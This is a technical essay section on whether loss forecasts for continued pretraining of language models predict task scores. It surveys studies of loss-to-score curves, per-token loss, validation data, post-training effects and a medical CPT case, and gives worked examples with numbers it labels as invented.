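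In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fitted a straight line relating loss to task score. The 31 public models they tested split text into tokens differently, so they measured loss in bits per character, which uses base-2 logarithms and divides by characters instead of tokens. For the general-purpose models, the average score on 12 tests lay close to the line, with a typical error of 3.1 points. The relation was much looser when the text and the tests covered different subjects, for example when they plotted mathematics scores against loss on web pages.

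For code, however, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) saw no clear relation when they put newer models on the same plot (*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*). They also used a broader set of coding tests, with a short extra training stage to keep the models from losing marks for badly formatted answers. On these tests, the logarithm of the score was linear in bits per character, which is the exponential formula with b = 0. They suggest that earlier studies saw a line because those studies covered only a short stretch of the curve. This is plausible, and it means that a good fit over a short range is weak evidence for which form to extrapolate.

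### A worked conversion

This example, in which all the numbers are invented, continues the earlier one of a 4-billion-parameter model with a specialist loss of 1.45 before CPT and a forecast loss of 1.318 afterwards. The developer downloads three general models from the same family and measures their loss on the held-out specialist text and their score on a four-option specialist exam. The fit gives a = 2.6, c = −1.5 and b = 0.25.

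| Model | Specialist loss | Exam score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small general model | 2.000 | 37.9% | measured |
| Medium general model | 1.600 | 48.6% | measured |
| Large general model | 1.300 | 62.0% | measured |
| Base model before CPT | 1.450 | 54.5% | curve |
| Base model after CPT | 1.318 | 61.0% | curve |

The forecast gain is 6.5 points. An error of 0.02 nats in the loss forecast would change it by about 1.1 points. The choice of formula matters more, because a straight line through the same three models gives 4.5 points. If the base model had started at a loss of 1.35 instead of 1.45, the exponential would give a gain of only 1.7 points, which is less than the typical error of Huang and colleagues' line.

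The developer can remove part of that error by testing the base model and using the curve only to predict the change in score. If the base model actually scores 52%, the forecast becomes 58.5%. A real fit also needs more than three models, so that some can be held out to check the curve, and the models should span a wide range of losses.

The invented curve is probably a little too steep. Near 1.3 nats, a difference of 0.05 nats on the curve corresponds to 2.7 points of accuracy. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the same difference between models of 150 million parameters corresponded to 1 or 2 points of average accuracy. The model with the lowest loss had the second-highest accuracy, and the scores are too noisy to rank the models precisely at differences that small.

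### The cost of the second fit

Fitting a score curve takes bigger models than fitting a loss curve, because very small models do little better than guessing on most tests. Gadre and colleagues used about 100 processor-hours on the models for their loss law and about 1,000 on those for the score curve. Most of the extra time went to one model with 1.4 billion parameters. When they left that model out, the error of their forecast for a 6.9-billion-parameter model rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

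The 0.05% applies to the average of 17 tests. Each was chosen because at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above guessing on it. Forecasts for single tests were far worse. The table gives each forecast's error for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, as a percentage of the true error rate, for three collections of training text. C4 and RefinedWeb contain web pages, and RedPajama also includes code and books.

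| Test | C4 | RedPajama | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 29.0% | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage | 15.0% | 14.4% | 16.6% |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science | 16.8% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible ending | 79.6% | 25.7% | 82.0% |
| Average of 17 tests | 0.1% | 0.05% | 2.9% |

Errors on individual tests cancel out in the average. But a law firm that wants a model to sort contract clauses is interested in only one task, so it should expect errors closer to those in the upper rows.

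### Eighteen predictable tests out of 46

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined the results of Gadre and colleagues for all 46 tests individually. They called a test predictable if its scores closely followed a straight line when plotted against a transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. (Their text applies the transformation to perplexity, apparently a slip, since the original formula uses the loss.) Eighteen of the tests (39%) met this criterion.

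The other 28 tests fell into five groups. On some, the score dropped as the loss improved, and on others it rose and then dropped. Some showed a noisy trend, and some showed no trend at all. In the "breakthrough" group, the score stayed flat and then climbed in an S-shaped curve, so no one could have predicted the climb from the models with higher loss alone.

The 39% figure is rough. Lourie, Hu and Cho don't define a close fit numerically, so another team could sort the same plots differently. The models had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and a test on which they were all guessing would show no trend even if larger models improved steadily on it. A developer starting from a much stronger model may therefore find more than 39% of tests predictable. The figure also depends on which tests were included, and it doesn't apply directly to a private task that nobody has plotted.

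Irregular results on some tests may have ordinary causes. The software that Gadre and colleagues used marked the wrong answers as correct on one test of social reasoning, and Lourie, Hu and Cho left that test out of their analysis. Scores on Commonsense QA rose and fell, but this was not visible in the well-predicted average of 17 tests that included it.

### Changing the text or the set-up

Lourie, Hu and Cho found that the relation between loss and task score also depends on which text the developer uses to measure the loss. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, and measured loss once on C4 text and once on a collection of code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, both groups lay on the same curve when loss was measured on C4 text. With loss measured on code, the C4 models appeared much better, reaching higher scores even at a worse loss.

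On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, RedPajama models scored higher than C4 models at a given loss on C4 text, but C4 models scored higher at a given loss on code. The models and scores were the same in both comparisons. The order probably reversed because C4 contains little code, so models trained on it had a high loss on code relative to their general ability.

The relationship between loss and task score also depends on the experimental set-up. Lourie, Hu and Cho took 200 saved models from another project, with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured their loss on C4 text. They then compared the results with those of Gadre and colleagues on ten tests that both projects had used. On Commonsense QA, the scores of Gadre and colleagues' models rose and fell, while those of the other project followed a clean curve. The two projects had used different prompts, model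 designs and numbers of answer options.

Scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend with loss in the second project because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend did appear in the first project, which covered a wider range. A developer who fits a curve to three similar general models could wrongly conclude, for the same reason, that loss is unrelated to performance on the task.

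### Predicting accuracy from the training budget

A developer can also skip the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy directly to the number of operations used in training, C:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. A and α are fitted separately for each test. With a hypothetical α of 0.2, a model with Q = 50% has a −log Q of 0.69. Ten times the compute divides that by 1.58, to 0.44, which raises Q to 65%. The formula predicts that accuracy approaches 100% as compute grows without limit. An extended version allows for tests that contain wrong or ambiguous answers.

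The formula holds at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, which Krajewski and colleagues set at 20, close to Chinchilla's. The project included 130 training runs, with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens. The team fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, enough to train a model of about 7 billion parameters at that ratio, and used it to forecast scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The forecasts were off by an average of 2.0 points across 12 tests. The error ranged from 0.5 points on a science exam to 5.6 on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics word problems.

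To cover other ratios, they used the Chinchilla formula without its floor, with −log Q in place of the loss:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

This conversion has four constants per test. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.8 points on runs left out of the fit, including all runs with 160 tokens per parameter.

Krajewski and colleagues found that the direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average, while two-step forecasts, which predict loss and then convert it to a score, missed by 4.4 to 4.7. They attribute the difference to compounding, since an error in the loss forecast carries over into the score. Loss tracked accuracy closely within the range of the runs, with an R² above 0.95 for most measures of loss, so the larger errors came from extrapolating beyond it. However, they tested only a straight line and a logistic (S-shaped) curve for the second step,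 not the exponential that Gadre and colleagues use, so the comparison does not rule out every two-step method.

A direct law of this kind can't forecast the benefit of CPT as it stands. Suppose a base model was trained on 2 trillion tokens and CPT adds 10 billion. Compute rises by 0.5%, and with the same invented α the formula predicts that a score of 55% will rise by about 0.03 points. A developer would have to give specialist tokens their own term, as the mixture law does for loss. Krajewski and colleagues list CPT among the cases that may need an extended formula.

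### How far the two results conflict

Krajewski and colleagues present their law as evidence against earlier claims that task scores cannot be forecast reliably. Their study and the earlier one were done under quite different conditions.

| | 39% result | Direct accuracy law |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 46, on most of which small models did poorly | 12 popular tests |
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 17 billion parameters |
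| Score plotted against | Validation loss | Training compute |
| Training text | Three collections | One mixture for each fit |
| Tokens per parameter | 5 to 640 | 20 in the two-constant law |
| Standard for success | A close fit to a line after transformation | Error on larger models left out of the fit |

Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs that scored within 5 points of random guessing. This removes the flat early part of a breakthrough curve, the part that makes such a test hard to forecast.

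They say that scores become predictable only above a certain scale, which differs between tests, and only with a fixed mixture of training text. When they trained on C4 alone, the formula still fitted eight tests, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. This agrees with Lourie, Hu and Cho, who found that changing the training text can alter or reverse the relation between loss and task score. The studies are therefore mostly compatible. Accuracy on well-chosen tests is predictable for one recipe at sufficient scale, but forecasts for an arbitrary test or another recipe often fail.

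The papers disagree on whether individual benchmark scores are inherently too noisy to forecast. The results on HellaSwag, where Krajewski and colleagues missed by 3.0 points and Gadre and colleagues by a large share of the error rate, favor the more optimistic view that individual scores can be forecast. But Gadre and colleagues had the harder forecast, because they extrapolated about 20-fold in compute from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

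### Linking losses across texts

Before these studies, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, had asked whether the loss on one kind of text can forecast the loss on another. They trained 528 models on six collections, from educational web pages to pure source code, and found that one formula linked the losses:

$$L_1 = K\,(L_0 - E_0)^{\kappa} + E_1$$

The amount by which one loss exceeds its floor is proportional to a power of the amount by which the other exceeds its floor: L₀ − E₀ = K(L₁ − E₁)^κ, where L₀ and L₁ are the losses, E₀ and E₁ are their floors, and K and κ are fitted. The formula worked for pairs of models with the same size and token count but different training text, and its predictions held for models with 20 times the compute of the largest run in the fit.

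Translating an existing scaling law to a new collection can take far fewer runs than fitting a new law. Given 88 runs on one collection, eight runs on a new one were enough to translate the law. For source code, the translated law had an R² of 0.986, compared with 0.987 for a law fitted to all 88 code runs and 0.450 for a law fitted to the eight code runs alone.

The formula also worked for a single model tested on two kinds of text, although the floor was different. For models trained on web pages with little code, each further drop in the web loss brought a smaller drop in the code loss. The fitted curves leveled off well above the code loss of models trained on code. So more general training alone can't replace training on text from the field, and the floor on specialist text depends on the model's training data.

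On multiple-choice tests, Brandfonbrener and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy. This loss changed smoothly even where accuracy would have stayed at chance. Each drop in training loss usually brought a larger drop in test loss than the one before. A developer can use the test loss to detect early progress, but the model may still choose a wrong answer even after its loss on the right one falls.

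Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, then examined what moves a model from one such curve to another. Using over 6,000 saved models, they varied the training text, tokenizer, architecture, size or training settings while keeping the rest matched. Changing the text produced a clearly different curve. Changing the size or training settings made almost no difference, and replacing the usual architecture with Mamba, which processes text quite differently, made only a slight one. Even removing duplicate pages from a collection shifted the curve slightly.

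They conclude that two models trained on the same text to a similar loss will perform about equally well on tests. Lourie and colleagues use this result as the basis for their warning about changes in training text.

### Two ways to reach the same loss

The curve that converts loss to score is usually fitted to general models of different sizes. A larger model in a family has a lower loss on specialist text, but it also predicts other text better and is usually better at following instructions and reasoning. All of these improvements affect its score on a specialist exam. Specialist loss works as a forecast because it falls as the other abilities improve.

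In the worked example, CPT brings the 4-billion-parameter model to a loss of 1.318, almost the same as the large general model's 1.300, so the curve gives them almost the same score, 61% and 62%. But the smaller model reached that loss by training on specialist text, which usually raises a model's loss on general text, as Wang and colleagues and several earlier groups observed. Its size has not changed, so it may still reason like a small model.

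Training on RedPajama lowered models' loss on code without a matching improvement on HellaSwag, so a curve fitted to C4 models that predicts HellaSwag scores from code loss would have overestimated the RedPajama models' scores. A hospital could make the same error with clinical notes if CPT lowers the loss mainly by teaching the model headings and abbreviations, while the exam tests diagnostic reasoning.

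The loss of a trained model doesn't separate such effects. In *Continued Pretraining of FinBERT on Finnish Histopathological Reports* (2026), the loss hardly changed on news that the base model had probably seen, but fell sharply on legal texts and pathology reports. The size of the drop mostly reflected how new the text was to the model.

The forecast can also be too low. If an exam tests facts that appear only in specialist text, general models of every size will do badly on it, and the curve will be too flat. CPT could then raise the score by more than forecast. Which error is larger depends on the task, so a developer can't correct the curve by subtracting a fixed number of points.

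Loss and score diverged in two CPT runs described earlier, the one by Siriwardhana and colleagues on company filings and the one on high-perplexity PubMed papers.

### Testing whether the curve carries over

The direct test compares a small model after CPT with a larger general model that has the same specialist loss. A researcher would measure the specialist loss and task score of several model sizes from one family, all trained on the same general text. They would then continue training the smaller models on specialist text, saving several checkpoints of each, and plot the checkpoints on the same axes. If the checkpoints lie on the general models' curve, a developer can use that curve to convert a loss forecast for CPT into a task score. The researcher would also have to repeat the runs, because a gap of 2 points could be noise, and include both tasks that mostly need facts from the field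 and tasks that mostly need reasoning.

The nearest existing comparison comes from Huang and colleagues, who did not design it as a test of CPT. They measured the Llama-2 models and the CodeLlama models, which Meta made by training Llama-2 further on code. The last two columns of the table below give the scores that a straight line and an exponential with b = 0 predict when fitted only to the three Llama-2 models.

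| Model | Bits per character, Python | Average coding score | Straight line | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 0.354 | 13.8 | 14.0 | 14.4 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 0.334 | 19.2 | 18.9 | 18.1 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 0.287 | 30.4 | 30.5 | 30.9 |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | 0.268 | 32.7 | 35.2 | 38.4 |
| CodeLlama, 13 billion | 0.251 | 37.1 | 39.3 | 46.7 |
| CodeLlama, 34 billion | 0.226 | 46.5 | 45.5 | 62.1 |

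The straight line forecasts the code-trained models' scores to within 2.5 points, although training on code raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 19 points. That model has a lower loss and a higher score than the general model ten times its size. The exponential's forecasts are 6 to 16 points too high. Both curves fit the Llama-2 models to within about a point, so the fit to those three models doesn't show which forecast to believe.

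All the CodeLlama losses lie below the Llama-2 range, so both forecasts are extrapolations. A line fitted to all 19 general-purpose models in the study covers more of the range. The CodeLlama models fall below this line by about 5, 4 and 1 points, in order of size, while the general-purpose models typically lie about 4 points from it. These gaps are consistent with either a small penalty for reaching a low loss through CPT or no penalty.

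Code is a favorable case because the tests ask for Python programs and the training text is full of them. The drop in loss was also large, about 0.2 nats per token if a token of code averages three characters. In many professional fields, the possible drop is only a few hundredths of a nat. A typical prediction error of 4 points hardly matters when the gain is 19, but it could hide the whole gain from training on company filings.

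*EvoLM* (2025) comes closer to the right design for CPT itself. The researchers took a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens and continued training it on up to 50 billion tokens of specialist text. They then gave each version the same further training on example answers and tested it. Scores on tasks from the field rose steadily with the amount of specialist text. However, the study relates scores to tokens rather than to loss, so it doesn't show whether a curve fitted to general models would have forecast them. Adding the loss on specialist text for each version and for several larger general models would make that test possible.

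During CPT, a developer can save the model at a few points and measure both its loss and its score on the intended task. In the worked example, a drop in loss from 1.45 to 1.37 should raise the score by about 4 points. If the score rises by only 1 point, the developer should base the forecast for the rest of the run on the observed ratio of score gain to loss reduction. The test needs enough questions to distinguish a 1-point gain from a 4-point gain. With 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points.

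## What the average loss leaves out

Every forecast so far is of the average loss over all tokens in the held-out text, and most tokens in a specialist document have little to do with the specialty. Suppose 95% of the tokens in a set of clinical notes are routine (grammar, headings, stock phrases) and have a loss of 1.0. The other 5% carry facts, such as the name of a drug, and have a loss of 4.0. The average loss is 0.95 × 1.0 + 0.05 × 4.0 = 1.15. Two CPT runs could lower this average by almost the same amount in very different ways.

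| | Before CPT | Routine loss falls by 0.1 | Fact loss halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on routine tokens | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Loss on fact tokens | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Average loss | 1.150 | 1.055 | 1.050 |
| Probability of the right fact | 2% | 2% | 14% |

The average losses after CPT differ by 0.005 nats, which is within the error of most loss forecasts, but only one of the runs makes the model more likely to produce the right drug name.

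In general, if group k makes up a share w_k of the tokens, the change in the average is

$$\Delta L = \sum_k w_k\,\Delta L_k$$

A scaling law forecasts only the average loss. If 5% of tokens are fact tokens and the other 95% are routine, a fall of 0.05 nats in the average could come from a fall of 1.0 nats on the fact tokens or 0.053 nats on the routine ones.

Averaging can also make the extrapolation inaccurate. Suppose the removable loss on routine tokens contributes 0.10/D^0.5 to the average and that on fact tokens contributes 0.10/D^0.1, because facts take longer to learn. Near D = 1, the total falls like a single power law with an exponent of 0.3. A developer who extends that law to D = 100 forecasts a removable loss of 0.050, but the true total is 0.073. The forecast is too low because it assumes that the early rate of progress, which was raised by quick gains on headings and stock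 phrases, will continue.

### Wikipedia topics and newlines

Training on a field can even raise the average loss on held-out text from the same field. In *Adaptation Odyssey in LLMs*, Öncel, Bethge and colleagues (2024) continued training three sizes of GPT-2 and two newer models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Each run made one pass over text on a single topic from either Wikipedia or scientific papers. Test perplexity fell on topics from the papers, such as astrophysics, but tended to rise on Wikipedia topics, such as agriculture. Çağatay Yıldız, who worked on the study, shows in an online summary, *Domain adapting LLMs*, that GPT-2's training loss fell in both cases, so training loss alone would not have revealed the problem.

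The Wikipedia topics were closer to GPT-2's original training text, and the closer a topic was, the more its perplexity tended to rise. This agrees with an earlier result from Gururangan and colleagues, whose model got slightly worse on news, which it already predicted well. Yıldız attributes the rise to the model overfitting the narrow new text. But on some Wikipedia topics the loss also rose on the first 3% of the training text, which the model had already seen, and overfitting normally lowers the loss on such text. I suspect the learning rate played a part. Restarting a finished model at a higher rate disturbs parameters that had settled, and on a familiar topic the model has little to learn that would make up for this.

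The rises are probably smaller on a typical topic than in the published plots, because Öncel and colleagues plotted the 20 topics with the most extreme changes in each experiment. They did not measure task scores.

Öncel and colleagues then looked at which tokens the model predicted worse after training, using OLMo-1B, a fully open model. Whatever topic it trained on, the model became much worse at predicting newlines, and they don't explain why this happened with some of the most common tokens in the text. After training on high-energy physics, it was better at predicting "asymptotic" and "projections" and worse at "specifically" and "complete". Yıldız's summary places the token results directly after the GPT-2 experiment, but the token analysis covers only OLMo-1B, so it is weaker evidence about why GPT-2 got worse.

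Higher loss on a few common tokens can easily outweigh a real gain. If newlines are 3% of the tokens and their loss rises by 2.0, the average rises by 0.06. In the clinical example, a fall of 1.0 on the fact tokens lowers the average by only 0.05. With both changes, the average loss would rise by 0.01 even though the right drug name had become 2.7 times as likely. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which a developer could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, but its loss on ordinary English would be terrible.

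### Scoring the terms that matter

The obvious remedy is to score only the tokens of interest. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, built a program that picks them automatically from any collection of papers. It works in four steps:

1. The program extracts about 300 key phrases for the field from the abstracts, such as "reinforcement learning".
2. It finds sentences in the full papers that are close in meaning to each phrase.
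3. It lists the terms that are frequent in those sentences, leaving out any that occur with nearly every key phrase.
4. It cuts each sentence just before such a term. The model must then predict the term, for example "replay" after "experience".

The score is the rank of the right token among all the tokens in the model's vocabulary, so 1 is best. Sharma and colleagues prefer ranks to probabilities because a rank depends only on the order of the model's guesses. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on example answers, changes how confident the model is in those guesses.

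Sharma and colleagues checked the ranks against 281 items that they had written by hand from a deep learning textbook. Across six base models, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99. Both tests cover one field, artificial intelligence, and ask a model to complete a sentence with a term. The result therefore shows that the program can replace a person in writing such items. The researchers did not test whether a better rank means a better diagnosis or a better contract review.

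The 0.99 also doesn't show that ranks are better than perplexity, because six models of different quality will fall in roughly the same order on most sensible measures. For base models, perplexity also agreed well with a reference test in economics. The evidence against perplexity comes from CPT. Sharma and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B separately on fields at varying distances from artificial intelligence, then compared each measure with a reference test written by Claude, another language model. The ranks had a correlation of 0.97 with the reference, and perplexity had a weaker one. When they trained the model on 12 fields in sequence, perplexity showed no clear relation to the reference.

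That comparison somewhat favors the ranks, because the reference was also a completion test scored by rank, and the perplexities came from a different collection of papers. In the 12-field experiment, the probabilities of the chosen terms showed the same pattern as their ranks. Most of the improvement probably came from choosing the right tokens rather than from using ranks. If so, a hospital could mark drug names and diagnoses in its held-out notes and track the ordinary loss on those tokens alone. It should be careful about discarding the best and worst fifth of the ranks before averaging, as the published method does, because the worst fifth may contain the rare drugs it cares about most.

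Developers of coding models have arrived at similar measures. In *SWE-PreTrain* (2026), Chai trained models on records of software agents at work, scored only the commands and edits in the held-out records, and used this loss to choose between designs before running any real coding test. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) counts only the loss on an agent's decisive actions. This loss ranked three base models in the same order as their scores on a test of repairing real software after identical fine-tuning. The losses were 0.149, 0.100 and 0.092 bits per byte, and the corresponding scores were 28.5, 53.1 and 61.2. A random ordering of three models would match the scores one time in six.

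Another approach uses several average losses and fits how much each one matters. For each of 13 benchmarks, *K2-Horizon* (2026) predicts the score from the losses on ten validation sets and the model's loss on its own answers to the benchmark's questions. It uses these fits to compare three mixes of training text. In runs with 1.5-billion-parameter models, the mix heavy in example answers scored best and the mix heavy in web pages scored worst. At 31 billion parameters, the forecast put the web-heavy mix first on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. Checking this reversal would require a full-size run for every mix, and forecasts are meant to avoid those runs.

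### The validation text

The average also depends on which documents the developer holds out, and duplicates are the best-known problem. Suppose 10% of the held-out tokens belong to passages that recur many times in the training text, and CPT cuts their loss from 1.5 to 0.3 nats. That alone lowers the average by 0.12 nats, more than in either run of the opening example, though the model may only have memorized those passages. Boilerplate has a similar effect even without exact copies, because a model quickly learns the wording of a consent form or a standard clause. A developer can remove repeated passages from the held-out text or report their loss separately.

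If the duplicates were in the base model's original training text, the error goes the other way, because the starting loss is too low and the gain from CPT looks smaller than it would on new documents. This risk applies to published court opinions and medical papers, but mostly not to private notes. OpenAI avoids the problem by testing on its own code, which it knows it has not published. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes measurements of 13 OpenAI base models on one fixed sample of that code.

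The perplexity filter that Que and colleagues applied to the mixture law's validation sets is harder to judge, since it can remove documents that are hard only because they are full of unfamiliar terms. If a tenth of the samples went from a loss of 3.0 to 2.6 during CPT and the rest from 1.4 to 1.3, the gain would be 0.13 nats on the full set but 0.10 if the filter removed that tenth. *Efficient Continual Pre-training for Building Domain Specific Large Language Models* (2023) instead selects high-perplexity documents for training, because they are more likely to contain something new to the model. High perplexity can mean either novelty or noise, so a developer should read a sample of the discarded documents before relying on the filter.

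### Training after CPT

Few people use the model that a scaling law describes, because developers usually apply instruction tuning after CPT. They may then add preference training, which makes the model favor answers that people or other models rate higher, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for answers that pass a check. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

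A developer choosing between CPT runs can ignore this if the later stages help every candidate equally, but they often don't. *No Second Run* (2026) covers the pretraining of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters (here about 3 billion of 30 billion) for each token. The researchers ranked 23 saved checkpoints by their average score on 22 benchmarks, then gave each the same small amount of instruction tuning and tested it again. The checkpoint originally ranked first came third, and the one ranked sixth came first. During two stretches of pretraining, the scores before tuning barely changed while the scores after tuning kept rising.

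Some of the reshuffling may come from the tests, since the researchers used different benchmarks before and after tuning. They also compared only benchmark scores, so the results don't show whether loss would have picked the winner. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gives more reason to doubt that it would. After the same training on mathematics, a checkpoint saved at 4.5 trillion pretraining tokens scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while one saved at 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%. Further pretraining lowered the model's loss on text like its training data but didn't make its reasoning carry over better to other subjects. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

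Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ran the experiment most relevant to CPT in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They made six copies of one partly trained model and trained each on a different final 500 million tokens, at most 1% of its earlier training data. After identical instruction tuning, the six scored within about one point of each other on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general capability. Identical preference training then produced very different results across the six, as did identical reinforcement learning. CPT also supplies the last text a model is trained on before instruction tuning, and Ponnock's run on company filings used a similar number of tokens. Two models trained on different specialist mixes may therefore score alike on every test after instruction tuning and still differ in the finished product.

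One reason is that reinforcement learning needs some successes to work with. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model makes a group of g attempts at a question and the algorithm strengthens whatever did better than the group's average. Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, show that when each attempt is simply right or wrong, the variance within the group, which drives the learning, is

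$$\frac{p(1-p)(g-1)}{g}$$

where p is the chance that an attempt is right. If p is close to 0 or 1, nearly all attempts get the same mark and the model learns almost nothing. The two runs in the opening example would fare very differently here, if a question's answer were a single fact token. With eight attempts, a 2% chance of the right fact gives a variance of 0.016, and at least one success in 14% of groups. A 14% chance gives a variance of 0.10, with at least one success in 69% of groups. Two runs with nearly the same average loss would thus start reinforcement learning with a sixfold difference in signal.

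Aphale and Liu saw the effect in a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which they instruction-tuned for different lengths of time. With longer tuning, the model's attempts became less varied, and the share of problems it solved within ten attempts after reinforcement learning fell from 0.806 to 0.481. Checkpoints that scored higher before reinforcement learning tended to do worse after it, so the common practice of picking the highest-scoring checkpoint would have been a bad choice here.

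Instruction tuning can also undo some of what CPT taught. Sharma and colleagues compared six models with their chat versions and found that the chat versions were generally worse at predicting field-specific terms. The chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B did worse in all four fields tested, while those of Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B did only slightly worse or improved. The test may be unfair to chat models because developers optimize them for conversation rather than for completing sentences from papers.

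### Comparing runs of the same model

The case for loss is strongest when a developer compares runs of one model on one validation text, because every run is then tested on the same mix of headings, newlines and facts, and none gets an easier test. Loss is also precise. The validation sets in *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models* (2024) each contain over a million tokens. If the losses of single tokens have a standard deviation of 2 nats, the average of a million has a standard error of 0.002, or somewhat more because tokens in the same document are related. The 50,000 fact tokens among them would still give an error of only about 0.01. Task scores are much noisier. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, found that they frequently rose and fell during a single training run.

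Loss also keeps some of its value through the later stages. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a model's pretraining loss and its score after instruction tuning had a rank correlation of −0.92, so a lower loss almost always went with a higher score. An exponential curve of the kind used to convert loss into a score had an R² of 0.70. Pretraining loss was also a useful summary for predicting results after reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* reports many cases in which a high score after instruction tuning was a poor guide to the result of reinforcement learning. It recommends two better guides, and one of them is a loss on held-out examples. (The other is the chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts.)

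These results are compatible with the reshuffled checkpoints. A rank correlation of −0.92 can come from runs that differ widely in loss, and an R² of 0.70 leaves 30% of the variation in scores unexplained, so either of two models with nearly equal losses could score higher. Loss can separate a clearly better run from a clearly worse one, but it is a poor way to choose between close candidates, and CPT forecasts often concern differences of a few hundredths of a nat.

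The comparison also requires that the models trained on the same text, or nearly the same. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on text collections from different years. They did not compare the models by loss on a fixed text, because that favors whichever model trained on similar text. They used ten benchmarks instead, though these were noisier. A hobbyist's results in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32l* (2026) show the problem on a small scale. A model trained on educational web pages had a worse loss than one trained on ordinary web pages (4.135 versus 3.944) but scored higher after instruction tuning (16.41 versus 11.32).

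CPT lies between these cases. Runs that differ only in length or learning rate use the same kind of text, so their losses can be compared fairly. Runs with different mixture ratios or differently chosen documents don't use the same kind of text, and the mixture law makes forecasts for both. To choose a mix, a developer can save a checkpoint from each small run, measure the loss on the marked specialist terms as well as the average, and give every checkpoint the same short instruction tuning before testing it. The developer could also fit the mixture law to the loss on the marked terms, since the formula needs only one number per measurement. Que and colleagues fitted only averages, so the developer would have to check on held-out runs that the law still works.

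## Medicine: held-out loss and clinical knowledge

The widest gap between improvement in medical loss and improvement in medical knowledge comes from a very small model. *MedLLM* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) trained a 100-million-parameter model on 29.5 billion tokens of general text, then continued training it on web passages chosen for their similarity to medical exam questions. Between steps 1,000 and 25,000 of this continued training, perplexity on held-out passages fell from 27.3 to 13.6, a drop in loss of 0.7 nats, but the exam scores barely changed.

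| Test | Before CPT | After 1.26 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams | 26.5% | 26.7% |
| PubMedQA, yes/no/maybe questions about the abstract of a research paper | 33.8% | 33.5% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 29.3% | 29.7% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that the model learned the style of medical text but had too few parameters to store the facts. They advise against using perplexity to choose between checkpoints at this size.

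They then fine-tuned copies of the model, with and without the CPT stage, on practice questions for each test, and finished with preference training, which rewarded right answers over wrong ones. MMLU has no practice questions, so for that test they used the model fine-tuned on MedMCQA. PubMedQA questions include the passage that contains the answer, while the other three tests require recall.

| Training | PubMedQA | MedMCQA | MedQA, US licensing-exam cases | MMLU |
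|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 55.0% | 32.8% | 25.8% | 31.1% |
| CPT, then fine-tuning | 57.9% | 33.9% | 26.6% | 29.7% |
| CPT, fine-tuning and preference training | 58.2% | 34.9% | 28.1% | 32.4% |

CPT helped most where the passage was supplied, raising the score by 2.9 points, and changed the recall scores by about a point in either direction. Even the 2.9-point gain could be noise, because the test has only 500 questions. About 55% of PubMedQA's answers are "yes", so the fine-tuned model did little better than one that always says yes. About 34% are "no", which is close to the score before and after CPT. PMC-LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on medical papers, scored 72.9%.

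None of this settles the matter for larger models. Guessing gets 25% on MedMCQA, and a modest gain in knowledge will not show up on a test the model can hardly do. Rahman and colleagues also measured the before-and-after scores with worked examples in the prompt, a method they call unreliable at this size. When they asked the questions directly, the model scored 30.0% on MedMCQA after CPT, but they don't report the base model's score under the same method.

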